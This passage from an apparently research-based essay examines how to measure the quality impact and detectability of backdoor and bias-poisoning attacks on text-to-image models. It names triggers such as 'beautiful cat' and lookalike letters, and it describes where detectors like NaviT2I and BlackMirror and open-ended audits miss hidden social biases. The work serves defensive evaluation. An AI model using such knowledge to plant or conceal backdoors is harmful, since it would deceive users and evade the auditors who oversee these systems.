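$$\mathrm{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

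Here $x$ and $x'$ are different pictures from the first set, and $y$ and $y'$ are different pictures from the second. If both sets come from the same distribution, a pair within a set is on average as similar as a pair across the sets, and the result is zero. The estimate leaves out comparisons of a picture with itself, which removes the bias. Its expected value is the same with 1,000 pictures as with 50,000, but it is noisier with 1,000 and can fall slightly below zero.

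*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) kept the pairwise comparison but replaced the Inception features with CLIP embeddings, producing a metric called CMMD. In the paper's tests, FID sometimes conflicted with human ratings and failed to track increasing image distortion, while CMMD did better. One explanation is that Inception was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, mostly animals and objects, whereas CLIP was trained on far more varied pictures and captions.

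This makes CMMD a good choice for ordinary prompts, where an evaluator wants to notice any change. It needs more care on triggered prompts, because CLIP embeddings carry a lot of information about the people in a picture. The CMMD between a poisoned and a clean model will therefore reflect both the planted bias and any loss of quality. FID and KID have the same problem to some degree. Lin and colleagues' utility metrics include FID but not KID or CMMD.

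### Comparing pictures made from the same noise

FID, KID and CMMD compare whole sets. An evaluator who runs both models with the same prompts and seeds can also compare the pictures one by one. The Structural Similarity Index (SSIM) does this in small windows across the two pictures:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

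In each window, $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two pictures. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1. LPIPS compares neural network activations instead of pixels, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

Both measures need matched seeds, because with different seeds even the same model would place the doctor somewhere else in the picture, and the similarity would be low. That low value is a useful second reference point, since it shows how similar two independent pictures for the same prompt usually are. An SSIM of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing whether different seeds would have given 0.6 or 0.2.

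A backdoored model's images can differ from the clean model's without being worse. BadT2I's images differ noticeably, with an LPIPS of 0.213, but its accuracy is within half a point of that of the Textual Inversion model, which is nearly unchanged. SSIM falls even if a doctor in the image moves slightly to the left, which doesn't make the image worse for users.

A biased image can still have a high similarity score, because a frown or a different skin tone may affect only a small part of the picture and barely lower the average over all windows. For triggered prompts, it would help to measure similarity only in the area outside the person. If the room and furniture stay nearly the same while the face changes, that is good evidence that the backdoor didn't affect the rest of the picture.

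### Preference scores

PickScore, which predicts people's preferences, is a version of CLIP that its developers trained on choices real users made between generated pictures. Huang reports it along with the other measures:

| Pictures | CLIPScore | FID | PickScore | SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.3633 | 39.30 | 21.81 | 1 |
| Negative module | 0.3637 | 39.14 | 21.77 | 0.699 |
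| Positive module | 0.3602 | 39.50 | 21.67 | 0.604 |
| Openly negative prompt | 0.3458 | 40.09 | 21.39 | 0.522 |
| Openly positive prompt | 0.3449 | 42.34 | 21.76 | 0.522 |

With the negative module, CLIPScore and FID both improve slightly and PickScore falls by 0.04. PickScore values look almost constant because they are on an unusual scale. The predicted chance that a person prefers picture 1 to picture 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

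$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

For a pair with the average gap, people would choose the negative module's picture over the original about 49% of the time. They would choose the positive module's picture about 47% of the time and the openly negative prompt's picture about 40% of the time. The openly negative prompt's fall of 0.4 points therefore reflects a clear preference for the original, even though it looks trivial in the table.

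Huang concludes that the attack has minimal impact on image quality, and the results support this for both modules. The measures can disagree, however. An openly positive prompt has the worst FID in the table but almost the same PickScore as the unmodified model. Cheerful pictures may look less like ordinary photographs but appeal to people just as much.

The 2026 study of attractive faces and reward models suggests that PickScore responds to who is in the picture, which is a further weakness in tests for bias. A backdoor that makes people look younger could therefore raise the score, and one that makes them look older could lower it, even if image quality stays the same.

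An evaluator could separate the two effects by explicitly prompting the clean model for the planted feature. For the old-person backdoor, the evaluator would compare the poisoned model's pictures of an old person eating with the clean model's pictures for a prompt that requests an old person. Both sets would then show people of about the same age. If PickScore, calculated with the neutral prompt for both sets, is still higher for the clean model, worse rendering becomes a plausible explanation.

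People can make the same comparison, and for a claim about quality their choices are better evidence than a program's prediction of them.

### Separate scores and a tolerable loss

Utility on ordinary prompts shows whether the attack harmed the model in general, while utility on triggered prompts shows whether the images a victim would receive are damaged in ways beyond the planted behaviour. A single average over both hides the second kind of damage because triggered prompts are rare. If one prompt in a hundred contained Rickrolling's trigger, the model's average score would be about 82.6%, compared with 83.4% on ordinary prompts alone, even though the model discards nearly everything else the user asked for whenever the trigger appears. Partial triggers need their own score for the same reason.

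The clean model also needs a separate score for each class of prompt. In the doctor results of Naseh and colleagues, the poisoned model scores 20.1 on triggered prompts and the clean model scores 22.1 on ordinary ones. Nearly all of this 2-point difference comes from the prompts rather than the poisoning.

"Unchanged" then needs a margin set in advance, just as it does for bias rates. Here the margin is the largest tolerable loss, $\Delta$, and it needs to work in only one direction, since an improvement in quality does no harm. If $\hat{d}$ is the poisoned model's score minus the clean model's, on a measure where higher is better, the data support the claim at the 5% level when

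$$\frac{\hat{d} + \Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} > 1.645$$

Naseh and colleagues give mean scores without standard errors, so readers can't run this test on the doctor result. Even the size of the loss is uncertain, because scores rounded to 20.1 and 20.2 could differ by anything from zero to 0.2. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts, the standard error with 300 prompts would be about 0.09. An observed loss of 0.1 would then rule out a true loss greater than about 0.25, which is enough for a margin of 0.5 but not for one of 0.2.

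The choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. Lyu and colleagues found that their backdoored car adapter scored 0.94 points below a harmless adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.60 points below one on Stable Diffusion XL (32.01 against 32.61). Both backdoored adapters would fail with a margin of 0.5, but could pass with a margin of 1 if the standard errors were small enough. A margin of 1 is generous, because by the earlier conversion even half a point is equivalent to about one picture in twenty being unrelated to its prompt.

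A margin is easier to justify in units that people understand. "At most two more failed questions per hundred" is clearer than a half-point drop in CLIPScore, and "people choose the clean model's picture no more than 55% of the time" is clearer than a change in FID. For measures without such a unit, the evaluator can base the margin on the variation among control fine-tunes, as with bias rates.

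## Whether people or detectors notice

CLIPScore, FID and SSIM measure how closely a poisoned model resembles a clean one. Naseh and colleagues also treat CLIPScore as a sign that the attack will go unnoticed, which is a different claim. Whether anyone notices depends on who is looking, how many pictures they see and what they already suspect, so the claim needs a test on observers. For the doctor backdoor, four kinds of observer matter:

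| Observer | What they see | What could reveal the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| User who makes one picture | One doctor reading | Almost nothing, since the picture is unremarkable |
| User who makes many pictures | Many doctors, but no clean model's output beside them | A higher share of dark-skinned doctors than the user expects |
| Auditor who suspects "doctor" and "reading" | As many pictures as needed, from both models | The excess bias |
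| Auditor who suspects nothing in particular | Pictures from whatever prompts the auditor tries | One odd pattern among thousands of possible ones |

An auditor who knows the trigger and the feature can easily detect the backdoor. Suppose this auditor generates one picture from each of ten prompts and calls the model poisoned if at least six show a dark-skinned doctor. At the bias rates in the October 2024 preprint, the auditor would wrongly call the clean model poisoned 0.4% of the time and miss the poisoned one 3% of the time. Much less is known about the other three observers.

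### People comparing two pictures

Huang tested the mood attack on 24 people, who each saw 20 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed, in random order, one picture from the unmodified model and one made from the same prompt and seed with a bias added. Participants first chose the picture they thought more likely to contain an implanted bias, then the one that better reflected a bias the researchers named. They could answer "not sure" to either question.

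The study covered three ways of adding the bias: putting emotional words in the prompt, applying one fixed shift to every prompt's embedding, and using the full attack, which adjusts the shift to each prompt. Each cell gives the percentages of participants who chose the altered picture, the original and "not sure".

| How the bias was added | Which contains an implanted bias? | Which is more negative? |
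|---|---|---|
| Emotional words | 57.5 / 22.5 / 20.0 | 75.5 / 17.5 / 5.0 |
| Fixed shift | 47.5 / 25.0 / 27.5 | 72.8 / 20.6 / 6.6 |
| Full attack | 35.8 / 35.7 / 28.5 | 67.3 / 8.9 / 23.8 |

(The answers on negativity for emotional words add up to only 98%, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

Participants often spotted the two cruder methods, so they evidently understood the task. With the full attack, they suspected the altered picture no more often than the original. But when the question named the mood, 88% of those who made a choice picked the altered one (67.3 out of 76.2). People can therefore see the attack's effect when they know what to look for.

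Huang interprets the 67.3% as the chance that the altered pictures make participants feel negative emotions. But participants were asked which picture reflected the bias, and people can recognise a gloomy picture without feeling gloomy.

### How precise the study is

The near tie between 35.8% and 35.7% looks more exact than it is. The 480 pairs were spread over three methods, and Huang doesn't say how many went to each. An equal split would give 160 pairs for the full attack. If $p_a$ is the share choosing the altered picture and $p_o$ the share choosing the original, the standard error of the difference over $n$ pairs is

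$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_a + p_o - (p_a - p_o)^2}{n}}$$

With 160 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −13 to +13 points. The true shares could be 42% for the altered picture and 29% for the original, which would mean that people do notice something.

The pairs may not have been split equally among the methods. In the answers about implanted bias, all six percentages for the cruder methods are multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 pairs per method. That would leave 400 pairs for the full attack and narrow the interval to about ±8 points. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

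Even if people can't tell the difference, an equivalence test would need about 2,450 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, or about 610 with a 10-point margin. The "not sure" option also makes the result harder to interpret, since a cautious participant may use it despite having a correct hunch. Requiring participants to choose and asking separately how confident they are would fix that.

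### From one pair to many pictures

An ordinary user has no original to compare with and hasn't heard that a bias may be present, which makes a bias harder to notice than in the experiment. But the user may also see hundreds of pictures, which could make it easier to notice because a weak signal in each can add up.

The study can't rule out that a person can pick the altered picture in 55% of pairs. Over 100 independent pairs, the source that person picked more often would be the altered one about 84% of the time. Real users would do worse because they don't keep a tally. Still, someone who fails to spot a bias in one pair might notice over many pictures that the people in them hardly ever smile.

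To test that, researchers could show each participant a gallery of, say, 40 pictures from either the poisoned or the clean model and ask whether anything about the set seems unusual. The clean group is essential because some people will report a pattern in any set of pictures, which is also why paired judgements need a null comparison. If 10% of the clean group and 30% of the poisoned group reported the planted feature, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person counts as one observation, however many pictures the gallery contains.

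Naseh and colleagues did not test their assumption that users overlook other details when a picture matches its prompt. The people in their study checked LLaVA's labels, so they already knew which feature to look for.

Huang's results give some reason to doubt the assumption. For the negative bias, the fixed shift lowered the average CLIPScore only from 0.363 to 0.360, yet participants suspected its pictures nearly twice as often as the originals. A nearly unchanged CLIPScore therefore doesn't guarantee that users won't notice. However, participants saw the original beside each altered picture, and the study mixed positive and negative biases, so it doesn't show that ordinary users would notice.

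### How to score a detector

The operator of an image service can also screen prompts automatically. A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold. Its detection rate, or recall, is the share of triggered prompts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate.

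The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates a busy service needs. The table below shows what two AUROC values would mean if the scores of triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width.

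| AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.0% | 85% | 63% | 33% |
| 85.5% | 44% | 20% | 6% |

The share of prompts that contain a trigger, $\pi$, determines how many alarms are real. This proportion is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Detection papers usually test on sets in which half the prompts are triggered. Li and colleagues report that their detector, BlackMirror, has an average detection rate of 95.4% and an average false-alarm rate of 15.1%. In a half-triggered set, those rates give a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 86%. If only one prompt in 1,000 were triggered, 100,000 prompts would produce about 95 correct alarms and 15,000 false ones, a precision of 0.6%. The natural trigger pairs in the bias backdoors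 are far rarer than one in 1,000. Accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also depend on the mix of prompts in the test.

### NaviT2I and the importance of the trigger

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues present NaviT2I, a detector that examines the model's internal activity. The lead researcher also led the work on BadT2I. NaviT2I blanks out each content word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the denoising network's activity changes at the first step, relative to the change in the text embedding. It flags the prompt if one word has a much larger effect than the rest.

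The new detector was compared with two older ones, UFID and T2IShield. UFID varies the prompt and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously similar, while T2IShield checks for unusual patterns in how the network links words to parts of the picture. The table gives AUROC values for 1,000 prompts per attack, half of which contain the trigger.

| Attack and target | Trigger | NaviT2I | T2IShield, better version | UFID |
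|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | "mignneko" | 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt replaced | Lookalike letter | 99.9% | 94.1% | 72.9% |
| Rickrolling, changed style | Lookalike letter | 99.8% | 80.2% | 69.1% |
| BadT2I, patch | Invisible character | 97.0% | 62.1% | 47.6% |
| BadT2I, patch | "I like this photo." | 89.7% | 70.7% | 62.4% |
| EvilEdit, one object replaced | "beautiful cat" | 85.5% | 57.8% | 42.7% |

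The older detectors do well when the backdoor takes over the whole picture, but perform close to chance on some of the narrower targets. NaviT2I does much better on those, though its results seem to depend more on the trigger than on the target. It detects a changed style almost perfectly when the trigger is a strange character, but the same kind of patch is harder to detect when the trigger is an ordinary sentence.

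NaviT2I does worst on EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat", the trigger most like "doctor" and "reading". Its accuracy there is 71.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the only triggered prompts in the test were ones on which the attack had worked. Li and colleagues tested NaviT2I separately and also found EvilEdit the hardest attack for it to detect, with a 62% detection rate and an 18% false-alarm rate.

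NaviT2I sets its threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed it. Li and colleagues measured 9.3% on average. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would require a threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, which would miss more triggered prompts.

### BlackMirror and the importance of the target

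BlackMirror needs only the prompts and the pictures. One model lists the objects in the prompt, and another lists those in the picture. If the picture lacks a requested object or contains an unexpected one, BlackMirror removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five more pictures from the shortened versions and checks whether the mismatch persists. It also checks separately for pasted patches and unrequested styles.

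| Attack | Change | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 100% | 28.1% |
| Rickrolling | Dog becomes cat | 100% | 4.0% |
| BadT2I | Patch added | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit | Cat becomes zebra | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| BadT2I | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 52.0% | 20.0% |

Detection seems to be harder when the target resembles what the user asked for, as in the last row. With the same method, attack and trigger, the detection rate falls from 90% for the dog and cat to 52%. A comparison of object lists can easily count "bike" and "motorbike" as the same object.

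Li and colleagues say in the text that false alarms stay below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit object swaps, but their results table lists 14.3% and 10.3%. They say they generated 200 prompts for each pair of original and target, yet the reported percentages fit about 50 test prompts per attack. For another attack, they report a false-alarm rate of 0%, apparently from 27 clean prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 11%. Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

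They also counted a triggered prompt as clean if another model didn't detect the target in the image. This is reasonable for a backdoor meant to turn a dog into a cat. It would work poorly for the doctor backdoor, because some triggered prompts produce light-skinned doctors and a clean model produces some dark-skinned ones.

Neither detection paper tests a hidden social bias, and BlackMirror's design suggests it would have difficulty detecting one. A picture of a dark-skinned doctor with a book would produce no mismatch between the two lists. BlackMirror might list Einstein's top hat as unexpected, but its threshold requires near certainty, averaged over the five extra pictures. At a bias rate of 47.4%, five independent pictures would all show a hat only about 2% of the time. Removing correctly drawn objects could also remove "Einstein" or "doctor", which is half the trigger.

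Screening for triggered prompts can't work against Huang's attack, which has no trigger. Some other attacks are built specifically to lower detection scores.

### Audits without a named target

An open-ended audit examines the model instead of screening single prompts, and the auditor doesn't have to choose in advance which bias to look for. OpenBias, for example, has a language model read a set of captions and propose attributes that might be skewed, such as people's age or clothing. The image generator then makes pictures from the captions, and a question-answering model records the attributes in them.

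This approach can miss a bias backdoor if it looks only for uneven results. For a feature with bias rate $p$, a common measure of skew is one minus the entropy:

$$\text{skew} = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when half the pictures show the feature and 1 when all or none do. Applying it to the bias rates of Naseh and colleagues gives:

| Target bias | Clean model: rate and skew | Poisoned model: rate and skew |
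|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2%, 0.32 | 80.8%, 0.29 |
| Female professor | 8.6%, 0.58 | 68.5%, 0.10 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 6.9%, 0.64 | 47.4%, 0.00 |
| Old Chinese person | 43.9%, 0.01 | 68.8%, 0.10 |

By this measure, three of the four poisoned models look fairer than the clean ones. The backdoor shifts outputs away from a bias the clean model already had, and the score doesn't measure the direction of bias. Comparing each attribute's rate with a clean model's would reveal the changes, if the audit included prompts with the trigger.

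An audit would also have to test the right attribute. A language model asked what might be skewed in pictures of presidents will probably list age, sex and skin tone, but may leave out the colour of the wall. A longer list is more likely to include the right attribute, but it also produces more chance findings. With 50 attributes and 200 kinds of prompt, an audit makes 10,000 comparisons, and about 500 would look significant at the 5% level even if the models were identical.

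Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 10,000 controls for this and raises the required z-score from 1.96 to about 4.6. With 50 independent pictures from each model, the doctor backdoor would typically score about 8, so the test would detect it if "doctor reading" were one of the 200 kinds of prompt. The yellow wall would score about 4.3 and narrowly escape detection. Retesting the most suspicious results on new pictures would probably catch it.

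In the abstract of the published version, Naseh and colleagues say that biased images are hard to detect without knowing the bias in advance, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates there. Researchers could measure this difficulty by giving auditors an unlabeled mix of poisoned models and control fine-tunes, then counting how many of each the auditors flag using a fixed number of images.
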